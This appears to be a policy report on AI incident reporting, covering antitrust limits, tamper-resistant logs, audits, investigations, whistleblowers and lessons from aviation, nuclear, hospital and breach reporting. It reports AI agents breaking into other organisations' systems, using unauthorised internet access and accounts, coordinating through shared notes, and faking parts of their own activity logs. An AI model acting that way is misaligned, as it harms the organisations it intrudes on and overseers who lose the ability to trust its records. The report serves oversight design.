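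Officials have a fair argument for withholding a transcript that shows how a model broke into a realistic computer network, but that argument doesn't extend to the whole report. In 2024 the American and British institutes published detailed results without including instructions for an attack. CAISI could do the same now, perhaps after a delay that gives the developer time to fix what the testers found.

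### Antitrust law and sharing between developers

Secrecy matters less if developers can warn one another directly, but American antitrust law makes their lawyers cautious. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic tells OpenAI about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models, customers benefit and the exchange is very unlikely to be illegal. If the two companies then agree that neither will release a new model until both have fixed the problem, they limit what customers can buy and may have to defend the agreement in court. Incident reports can also contain release dates or computing capacity, which competitors should not discuss.

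The antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act covers only cyber threats and applies only while the Act is in force. The Act's latest short extension was due to end on 11 December 2026. In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to renew it for ten years through the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version of the bill included the renewal, but the Senate version did not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, wants any long extension to come with limits on CISA, the cyber agency, to protect free speech.

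A government can reduce the antitrust risk by acting as an intermediary between developers. A developer that reports to an agency on its own initiative isn't making an agreement with a competitor. The agency can remove names and release dates and send the technical lesson to every developer at the same time.

Developers have less protection when they discuss slowing down AI development. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Similar public statements won't be enough to prove the claim, because American courts require evidence of an actual agreement. But if a judge lets the case proceed, the subscribers could demand the companies'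 private messages about safety, and that prospect alone may make executives reluctant to discuss safety in writing.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that safety work need not wait for one. Altman is probably right about warnings and test methods, which companies already share through the Frontier Model Forum. A joint decision to delay training or releases is much closer to what the Sherman Act forbids, and a waiver would make a real difference there. But companies could abuse the waiver by using a safety agreement to hold back a cheaper rival or avoid the cost of competing. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

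## Investigating incidents and checking that reports are complete

A developer's report leaves out whatever the developer did not notice, did not record or chose not to mention. For example, OpenAI's first statement on the Hugging Face breach did not mention that the agents had also used accounts on four other online services. An official who had only that statement would have had no reason to ask about those accounts.

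### Logs and other evidence

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA includes a practice on collecting, keeping and analysing evidence. As Hoefer summarises it, developers should preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did, find the root cause and write an after-action report. They should also strengthen their controls before restarting anything.

To reconstruct an incident, investigators put the agent's instructions, its commands and the replies it received in chronological order. They can also rerun the model from the same starting point, but a single rerun proves little because a model's output is partly random. Suppose an agent got around a firewall, and investigators suspect that one oddly worded instruction contributed. They could run the task 100 times with the instruction and 100 times without it. If the agent gets around the firewall in 12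 of the runs with the instruction and one of the runs without it, the instruction probably contributed. These reruns require the exact version of the model, so a developer that withdraws a misbehaving model should keep a copy.

A common way to make a log tamper-resistant is to chain its entries together with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different string. The software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

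h(n) = H(h(n−1), entry n)

If somebody edits entry 500 in a log of 1,000 entries, the stored hashes no longer match from entry 500 onwards. To stop an intruder from hiding the edit by recalculating those hashes, the developer keeps a copy of the latest hash on a computer that its agents can't reach.

A hash chain can show that a log entry was changed later, but not that it was false when the agent wrote it. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs, according to METR's investigation, so a developer shouldn't rely on an agent's account of itself. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend sending any network access that agents need through a monitored gateway. The gateway can record each connection independently of the agent.

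Developers also have to keep the logs long enough to investigate incidents they discover months later. Anthropic didn't discover the May 2026 visa application until late September. If it had deleted test logs after 90 days, the record would have disappeared by the end of August. Storage space is a weak reason to delete logs. At 50 kilobytes each, the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched would take up about 24 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Customers' conversations are harder to keep because developers often promise to delete them.

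GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years, but sets no retention period for logs. The EU Code requires signatories to keep their records of a serious incident for at least five years, but this doesn't help preserve logs that nobody has examined yet.

### Tracing an action to an agent

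GovAI also recommends more reliable "agent attribution", which means being able to tell which agent took an action and who was running it. Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police both learned whose agents were responsible only when the developer told them.

A developer could give each agent its own login credentials and record them alongside the model version, the task and the team in charge. A victim who supplied an internet address and a time could then get an answer in minutes. The system would work less well against an agent that steals a password, because the victim's logs would show the password's real owner. It would fail for stolen or openly published models, whose users have no reason to register their agents.

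### Root causes

A root-cause analysis looks for both the fault and the decisions and conditions that allowed it to happen. After the July crash, OpenAI fixed the immediate fault by rebuilding the shared software system, but the agents broke into Hugging Face within days of the restart. If OpenAI had first asked why its agents were using the system to leave notes for one another, it might have found the unauthorised internet access in May.

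The after-action report should record the answer, along with who will fix each problem and by when. GovAI would require developers to write such plans, and someone would check that they carry them out.

The details of the federal practices are far from settled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work. A company that follows every practice is still investigating itself, and its engineers will find it harder to write that a vice-president ignored a warning than to be candid about a software bug.

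### Independent investigation

When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let them review only an 18-day period, although its own timeline covers 71 days. The investigators therefore couldn't examine the warning signs in May or the days in which OpenAI worked out what had happened. GovAI concludes that the year's voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

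To be independent in practice, an investigator would need to choose which dates to examine, have access to the original logs and the model, interview staff without their managers present, and have the right to publish findings after removing details that would help an attacker.

No existing body is an obvious choice to investigate incidents. METR has the technical skill but no legal powers, Cal OES is mainly an emergency-management office, and CAISI is small and increasingly close to the White House. The most practical arrangement would be for a public body to order the investigation, set its scope and hire specialists to do the technical work.

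GovAI would require independent investigations only for "sufficiently serious" incidents and near misses, so someone has to decide which ones qualify. None of the 12 incidents counted earlier would clearly qualify if the test were injury, but at least six would if it were a model breaking into another organisation's systems: the Hugging Face breach, the hijacked German website and Anthropic's four break-ins. If five investigators spent two months on each of the six, the work would take 60 person-months, or a full year for a permanent staff of five. A sensible rule would also cover any case in which a model deceived its monitors, because the developer's own account is least reliable then.

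California and the EU don't require any of this, probably for different reasons. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits, legislators wrote SB 53 mainly as a transparency law. The EU relies on the developer's own analysis of the cause, but Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission could use this power after a serious incident, but it doesn't have to. Evaluating the model also wouldn't necessarily explain why the company's staff missed a warning.

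### The auditors under the White House Accord

Auditors can check a developer's controls before something goes wrong, while investigators arrive afterwards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House Accord of 29 September 2026 provides for voluntary audits. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the accord's four layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

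The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's task force on 3 December. They agreed that by 31 December they would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

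So the companies can hire auditors a month before they have the standards that the auditors would check. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments requires an auditor to publish its findings or send them to the government, so an auditor could find a serious problem and tell only the company that hired it.

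The company also chooses its auditor, which has caused problems before. A 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Facebook to hire outside assessors to check its privacy programme. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's controls were working effectively. The report covered a period in which the company learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on Facebook users.

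The accord aims at the right problem. Its controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", and most of the incidents of 2026 involved such access. An internal team can also see odd behaviour on the day it happens, but OpenAI's experience in May showed that seeing it isn't enough. The new teams will do much more good if they can stop a test themselves, or at least take a warning straight to the board.

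### How an auditor could find missing incidents

An auditor who reads logs at random is unlikely to find rare incidents. With a random million of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts, the auditor would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing any of the four break-ins.

Testing the monitoring system makes more sense. The auditor could stage 50 harmless incidents, such as an agent connecting to a forbidden address that the auditor controls, and count how many the developer notices. If the developer notices 40, it probably misses about a fifth of real incidents of that kind. An outsider can do this without warning the monitoring team.

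The auditor can also estimate how many incidents remain undiscovered by comparing two separate searches of the same logs. Suppose the developer's monitoring found 30 incidents and the auditor's search found 20, of which 12 were on the developer's list. The auditor's search found 40% of the developer's incidents (12 of 30). If it also found 40% of all incidents, the total is about 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50. The two searches together found 38, so about 12 remain undiscovered.

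That estimate assumes the searches are independent, which they rarely are. Both tend to find the obvious incidents and miss the subtle ones, so the real total is probably higher. Officials could still learn from it roughly how many incidents the developer has failed to notice, which no incident report shows now.

### California's auditors and embedded evaluators

California has begun to regulate the organisations and auditors that check AI systems. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models and systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Governor Newsom says he ordered state agencies in September to bring both laws into effect faster.

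A register can exclude an auditor with an obvious conflict of interest, such as a large investment in the company it audits, but it doesn't ensure that an honest auditor sees enough evidence. A registered auditor hired to review a developer's written policies may never look at a log. The state's November recommendations go further and call for mandatory independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. Including training matters because OpenAI's agents first misbehaved during a training run, long before a pre-release audit would have started.

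AB 1 would place state-assigned evaluators inside the largest developers. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the state's dependence on voluntary reporting and argues that public accountability "cannot rely simply on the companies' willingness to share information".

An evaluator who works in the developer's offices can ask about a strange log entry the same afternoon, and can learn about models that the company uses internally but never releases. The developer also wouldn't choose its own evaluators. They could still miss a lot, because a few people can't follow the work of thousands of engineers. They may also come to share the outlook of colleagues they see every day. Moving them between companies every year or two would help prevent this and let them apply lessons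 from one developer at the next, although each company would worry about them revealing its secrets to competitors. The state would also have to recruit people who could earn far more working for the developer.

### False statements and penalties

None of these checks works well if a developer can mislead the checker without consequences. SB 53 prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

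The ban works better against developers that conceal incidents than against those that never found them. If a developer knows that its model broke into three companies but tells Cal OES about only one, its statement could well be misleading. A developer that knows about only one because it searched a single month of logs can probably rely on the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It would be in a safer legal position than a company that searched the whole year and hesitated over what to disclose.

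SB 53 requires both large and smaller companies that train frontier models to report incidents, but only large developers face the law's civil penalties if they don't. Only the attorney general can sue for those penalties, so an organisation such as the Midas Project can complain publicly about a developer but can't take it to court under SB 53.

### Subpoenas and the FTC

The attorney general can also demand evidence. Duball reported in autumn 2026 that California's Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, had subpoenaed OpenAI that year. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and California officials can issue one during an investigation without first filing a lawsuit. It isn't an accusation, and a company that receives one may have complied with the law.

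A subpoena is the strongest of these tools for finding out what a company knew. Investigators can use it to get drafts, internal messages and testimony from people the company would not have offered for interview. In the Hugging Face case, it could cover the weeks in May that METR and Redwood could not review. But investigators have to know roughly what to ask for, and a company can withhold its lawyers' privileged advice and can't hand over logs it never kept.

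The FTC, which also has an inquiry under way, enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices that has no computing threshold and doesn't require a catastrophe. The ban could give some legal force to the voluntary promises. A company that falsely told customers an external auditor was monitoring its models would risk an FTC case, even though the White House Accord is only "morally binding".

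The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can get an order that binds the company for years and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 over violations of its 2012 order. For a developer, an order requiring outside checks for 20 years could matter more than California's $1 million fine. But the FTC protects consumers, so it would have a weaker case over an internal test that no customer had relied on.

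### Employees who report

Auditors and investigators often need an employee to tell them where to look. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing "covered employees" who report concerns to the authorities or to the right people inside the company. To be protected, the employee must reasonably believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

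Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. They must give an employee who reports a concern monthly updates on the investigation. Every quarter, they must share the reports with officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

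Critics say these rules cover too few people. A covered employee is one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 53 might not protect a network engineer who notices that a training run is sending data to an unknown address, because the engineer may have no responsibility for catastrophic risk. Contractors aren't covered at all, although an outside testing partner was responsible for the open internet connection in Anthropic's summer incidents.

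The criticism is fair, but an older California law partly fills the gap. It protects employees generally when they tell the government or a manager about something they reasonably believe is illegal. The network engineer would therefore be protected if they reported a suspected violation of SB 53. They would have much less protection for reporting something dangerous but legal, a common situation because SB 53 bans so little. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026, also protects contractors, former staff and job applicants, but someone working in San Francisco couldn't rely on it in an American court.

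AB 1 would strengthen whistleblower protections. The simplest improvement would be to protect anyone who works on or around a frontier model, whatever their job title.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

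The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI's stated objection was to how METR was communicated with, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether the dismissals were justified. A developer has good reason to control what its staff tell even trusted outsiders, because an evaluator's computers may be easier to break into than the developer's. The researchers may have shared something METR did not need to know. Or they may have told METR what it needed to do its work, and OpenAI may have enforced a vague policy harshly. To judge this, the public would need to see the policy and know what kind of information the researchers shared.

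SB 53 would probably not protect a disclosure to METR in either case, because outside evaluators are not among the recipients it lists. It would protect covered employees who took the same concern to a manager or the attorney general, if it involved a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. But much of what an evaluator needs to hear is more ordinary. A researcher might mention that a test ran on an old version of the model, or that the interesting failures happened a week before the period under review. Employees wouldn't report such details to the attorney general, but they could change the evaluator's conclusions.

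The dismissals are therefore likely to make staff more careful with evaluators, whatever the truth about these three people. An employee who isn't sure whether a detail is confidential will ask a lawyer first or leave it out, and the evaluator won't know that anything is missing. Developers could reduce the damage by agreeing in writing, before an evaluation starts, which subjects their staff may discuss freely and who decides when there is doubt. The companies that signed the White House Accord have until the end of December to hire auditors, and they could put these terms in the contracts.

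## What mandatory and voluntary reporting has achieved in other industries

AI reporting laws are too new for anyone to have measured whether they prevent harm. California's first annual figures are not due until 2027. Aviation, nuclear power, medicine and data security have had reporting systems for much longer. Researchers have measured how much harm hospital reports miss, and whether data-breach laws reduce identity theft. The evidence from aviation and nuclear power is mostly historical, but people in those industries have thought harder about how to get people to report.

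### Confidential reports in aviation

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had a close call on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The October warning had not reached the TWA crew, and accounts differ on how far it got. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* says it stayed inside United. Linda Connell, who ran NASA's reporting system, told AOPA, an association of American pilots, that United told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which "didn't know what to do with the information".

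The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975. Connell said that it had received no reports after six months, and that the airline pilots' union told the FAA it would need a different recipient. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA as accepting that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. NASA can't fine pilots or suspend their licences, so it took over in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month from the start. It works like this:

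1. A pilot, air traffic controller or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of something unsafe. Their name and contact details go on a strip at the top of the form.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. An analyst may phone the reporter with questions.
3. If the hazard needs attention, NASA sends an alert, without names, to an organisation that can fix it.
4. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and later destroys the original report.
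5. Analysts add selected reports to a public database, without identifying details, and print extracts in a monthly newsletter.

NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

The reporter also gets limited immunity. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported to NASA within ten days. The mistake must have been unintentional, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. The ten days start when the pilot noticed the mistake or should have noticed it. AI incident deadlines run from discovery and have no "should have noticed" clause.

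By the end of 2023, ASRS had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. Immunity can't be the only reason people report, since AOPA says about 42% of reports have nothing to do with rule-breaking. ASRS has had difficulty handling the volume. Connell told InvestigateWest, a news organisation, that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report within three days but fully processed only 20% of them.

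The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic stopped much of the world's flying, and then rose again.

Some alerts from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) have led to repairs. After one about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. But NASA's briefing counts only reports and alerts, and does not estimate how many accidents they prevented. American airlines became much safer after ASRS began in 1976, but they also adopted collision warnings, better simulators and more reliable engines during that period. Researchers cannot easily separate the effect of ASRS from these changes, because every American pilot could use it and there is no similar group without it to compare.

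ASRS is therefore good evidence that people will report their own mistakes to an agency that can't punish them, but weak evidence that the reports prevent crashes. The effect of sending reports to NASA instead of the FAA also can't be separated from the effect of immunity, because the FAA's deputy administrator insisted on strong immunity as well.

### Nuclear deadlines and shared lessons

Nuclear power resembles frontier AI more closely, because a small number of companies run all of America's commercial reactors. The worst accident at a US commercial reactor also followed a missed warning. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and its core survived. Engineers at the company that designed the reactor wrote memos about the danger, but no clear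 warning reached other plants. On 28 March 1979, much the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and about half the core melted.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident criticised the failure to pass on the lesson. Similarly, the warning signs that an OpenAI team saw in May 2026 did not reach the people who needed them.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, sets deadlines according to severity. For most of this century, its main rules have been:

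| What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The plant declares an emergency | Immediately after telling state and local authorities, and within one hour |
| The plant's operating limits force it to shut down, or emergency cooling water enters the reactor system | 4 hours |
| A main safety barrier is seriously degraded, or a fault could have stopped a safety system from working | 8 hours |
| Written report on these and some lesser events | 60 days after discovery |

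These deadlines apply whether or not anyone is injured. A company must report a fault that could have disabled a safety system even if the plant never needed that system. It first phones a centre that the NRC staffs day and night. It explains the cause, its corrective actions and any similar past events later, in a written report, so it can warn officials before it has an explanation ready. California's AI law requires only the early report.

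The companies also set up their own system through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979. INPO collects accounts of events at every plant, works out which ones hold lessons for other plants and sends those lessons to all operators. Its teams visit the plants to check whether staff have acted on them. INPO also grades each plant, and a poor grade can raise the plant's insurance premiums.

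INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily, partly because releasing them could discourage companies from sharing more. The NRC publishes most of the event reports that companies must file, so the public can read about what went wrong at a plant but not about how industry peers evaluated its management.

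In the two decades after Three Mile Island, American reactors had far fewer unplanned shutdowns and produced electricity for much more of the year. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably contributed, but over the same period the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules and the companies running the reactors spent heavily on training and equipment. All of these companies joined INPO, so here too there are no non-members to compare them with.

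### Harm that hospitals did not notice

To find out what a reporting system misses, somebody has to count the events independently. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general's office at the US Department of Health and Human Services, reports such a count for hospitals. The office used a random sample of 780 patients who had left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Reviewers screened the medical records for signs of trouble, and doctors then examined 420 cases in detail. The doctors identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, whether or not anyone had made a mistake.

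The office asked the hospitals whether their internal reporting systems had recorded each event. All 189 hospitals that replied had such a system, but they had recorded only 40 of the 293 events they answered for, or about 14%. They had recorded two of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability. The true recording rate may be somewhat higher, because the hospitals were searching for records about two years old and may have worried about liability.

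Administrators mostly blamed misunderstanding. They thought staff had not considered 62% of the events reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious error or the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported. Administrators may not know what their staff are afraid of, so fear could matter more than these answers suggest.

Staff were much more likely to report events that were easy to recognise. They reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 events involving catheters. A fall happens at a particular moment, while an infection develops over several days and may look like part of the patient's illness.

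Reports also led to few changes. Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 recorded events and changed their policies after five, or under 2% of all the events the office asked about.

A legal duty to report did not ensure that hospitals reported adverse events. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting* (2012) found that state rules required hospitals to report 35 of the events it examined, but hospitals reported only three. For 31 of the other 32, hospitals had no record that staff had noticed an event. Six of the unreported events contributed to a patient's death. Larger fines would have helped only if they had led hospitals to detect more events.

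The office repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospitals often used narrow definitions of harm. They had captured 94 of 266 events (35%), and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The 35% is not directly comparable with the earlier 14% because it also counts events that hospitals found through other kinds of monitoring.

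In the newer sample, hospitals also failed to report harm they knew about. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) identified 15 events that hospitals had captured and were required to report to a federal system, a state or both. They reported five, even though failing to report to the federal system can reduce a hospital's Medicare payments. Some failures came from misreading the rules. For example, one hospital decided that a patient had arrived with an infection, but reviewers found that it developed more than three days after admission.

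Even obvious harm can go unreported. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* lists a 2025 study that found nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and hospitalization among Medicare-enrolled residents.

Under-reporting is at least as bad for drugs and medical devices. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of harmful drug reactions and found that a median of 94% went unreported. Congress's audit office estimated in 1986 that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries from devices.

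Drug regulators still find these reports useful because a few doctors describing the same rare reaction can reveal a danger that a clinical trial was too small to detect, even if most cases go unreported. The reports are far less useful for estimating how common a harm is. Much the same would be true for an AI regulator. Every developer could learn from one good account of an agent escaping its test environment, but the number of such accounts would be a poor measure of how often agents escape.

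For about 20 years, the FDA also let some device makers combine their reports of familiar problems into summaries, which went to a database that the public could not see. Doctors who searched the public database did not know how many reports were missing. Officials who accept summaries of minor AI events should therefore publish the totals so that outsiders do not draw the wrong conclusions.

### Breach-notification laws and identity theft

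The best statistical evidence on mandatory reporting comes from American data-breach laws, because states passed them at different times. Researchers can compare a state that has just passed a law with states that haven't yet. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, illustrates the method with two states. In Colorado, which adopted a law, reports of identity theft fell from 92.5 to 89 per 100,000 people between 2006 and 2007. In New Mexico, which had no law, they rose from 83 to 87.5. If Colorado would otherwise have followed New Mexico's trend, the law prevented eight reports per 100,000 people:

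(89 − 92.5) − (87.5 − 83) = −8

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, extended this comparison to the whole country from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws cut identity theft by 6.1%. A manuscript version by Romanosky and colleagues, which gives 5.7%, explains the method. They divided the eight years into half-years, which gave them 800 observations for the 50 states, and estimated an equation of this form:

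log(identity theft reports) = β × law + other factors + state effect + period effect + error

The law variable is 1 if the state had a law in force in that half-year and 0 otherwise. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, and the period effect removes changes that affected the whole country. The other factors include income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. β is the estimated effect of the law after these adjustments. In the manuscript it was −0.057, with a 95% confidence interval from a 1.7% reduction to a 9.8% reduction.

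This method is valid only if states didn't pass laws in response to their own identity-theft problems. The researchers found that states with more identity theft did not pass laws sooner. Legislatures often copy one another, and bills took between about two and 30 months to go from filing to taking effect. The result held when the researchers left out individual states and years, and when they accounted for newspaper coverage that might have prompted more victims to come forward.

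However, the estimate is fragile. When the researchers used the rate per 100,000 people instead of the logarithm, the effect was about 4% and only marginally significant. Stricter laws did no better than weaker ones, and the benefit seemed to fade after a year. Romanosky and colleagues had found no significant effect in an earlier draft that used data only up to 2006.

The published abstract describes a 6.1% fall in identity theft caused by data breaches, but the estimate is based on all reported identity theft. If breaches caused 35% of it, the highest share the paper cites, a 6.1% fall in the total would mean a fall of about 17% in the part caused by breaches. An effect that large would be surprising, because many people ignore the notification letters.

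Kesari used a newer method and tested individual provisions. He compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of states without it, choosing the weights so that the average closely matched the adopting state's earlier record. The estimated effect is the difference between the two after adoption.

| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| First breach-notification law | −5.6% |
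| Company must notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Fixed time limit for telling consumers | −9.3% |
| Company must notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Consumers can sue | −3.4% |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | About +5% |

The estimates can't be added together, because states often adopted several provisions at once. Kesari also can't tell why notifying a regulator helps. Officials may investigate, or companies may take more care because they could be investigated. A national company may also change its practices everywhere after one state changes its law, which would make the effect harder to detect. The basic result still makes sense, because a regulator can do more with a report than a consumer can with a letter.

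The result in the last row is only a weak reason not to report near misses to a government. Under those laws, consumers receive warnings about low risks and may stop reading them, whereas an official can sort reports by severity.

Other researchers have tested whether the laws reduce breaches themselves, with conflicting results. Greenwood and Vaaler's *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) found "precisely estimated nulls", meaning the effect was close to zero and the data were good enough to rule out a large one. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* also compared states that adopted laws at different times, but found that breaches fell significantly. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question "far from settled".

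Breach disclosure laws are hard to evaluate partly because they change the data. Companies disclose more breaches once they have to, so a successful law can look like a failure. Romanosky and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring identity theft, which victims report whether or not a company discloses the breach. California will have the same problem if it widens its definition of an AI incident. Reports will rise, and critics could present the rise as evidence that AI has become more dangerous or that the law isn't working.

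### Investor disclosure and threat sharing

The SEC's rule on cyber incidents has applied to listed companies since December 2023, but there is no comparable evidence on whether it improves security. Its early history mostly shows how companies respond to an unclear threshold. Many companies disclosed incidents under the new heading before deciding whether the incidents were material. In May 2024 an SEC official asked them to use a different heading in those cases so that investors could pick out the serious ones.

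In November 2023, a month before the rule took effect, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it had attacked, had failed to disclose the attack. A duty to report publicly gives extortionists an additional threat that a confidential report to an agency would not.

A weakness of voluntary sharing is that participants can leave. CISA runs a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing, through which companies and government agencies exchange indicators of attacks. In September 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that between 2020 and 2022 the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% and the number of participants by more than half. One cause was that a major federal contributor had stopped sharing over security concerns. CISA also had no proper plan for recruiting and keeping participants.

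The legal protections for sharing were in force throughout those years. They may have been necessary, but they weren't enough to keep people using a service that gave them less and less in return. An AI warning system with only five or six contributors would be even more vulnerable to departures, since losing one developer could remove a large part of the information.

### Which design features have the most support

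Four features come up repeatedly in these systems. The table ranks them by the strength of the evidence.

| Feature | Best evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A recipient that doesn't punish the reporter | Pilots sent the FAA nothing in six months, then sent NASA about 400 reports a month | Stronger immunity arrived at about the same time |
| 2. Protection for reporters | Pilots have filed more than two million reports under a system with immunity and anonymity | Legal protection did not stop CISA's sharing programme from shrinking |
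| 3. Feedback to those who report | NASA's newsletter and INPO's lessons are central to two long-lasting systems | Nobody has measured the effect of feedback separately |
| 4. Low burden | Hospital administrators suspected that busy staff had no time to report | Their suspicion is the only direct evidence |

The first two factors are hard to separate, and the evidence for even the first is a single historical episode, as told by the head of the system that succeeded. Low burden ranks last because researchers have barely tested it, but it may still matter a great deal.

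Kesari's results support reporting to a regulator, while NASA's experience in the top row supports keeping the regulator out, probably because the two systems take reports from different kinds of reporter. A pilot who reports a personal mistake is risking a career and needs a recipient who can't end it, whereas a company that reports a data breach is more likely to fix its security if the recipient has some power over it. The AI industry could use both arrangements, with a confidential channel for individual engineers and a mandatory one for developers.

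The four features do little about events that nobody notices, which were the main problem in the 2012 hospital studies. Better detection and clearer definitions would have increased reporting in those hospitals more than immunity would.

### Why AI may be too different

There are serious reasons to doubt these comparisons. A pilot who reports to ASRS is hard to identify among the more than 100,000 reports it receives in a year. There are so few frontier developers that removing a company's name from a report would seldom conceal its identity, and Cal OES will face this problem in its annual reports.

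AI developers also have different incentives from pilots and nuclear companies. Pilots have a personal stake in preventing crashes because they are usually on board. Nuclear companies in 1979 were mostly local monopolies, so they lost few customers by helping one another, and another meltdown could have turned the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for that reason. AI developers compete for the same customers, and the harm from an incident may fall mainly on outsiders.

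Reactors also run for decades with much the same equipment. A developer may replace a model within months, so a lesson about that model could be out of date before a 60-day report arrives. Unlike reactor equipment, AI agents can also falsify the evidence investigators use, as OpenAI's agents did when they faked parts of their own logs.

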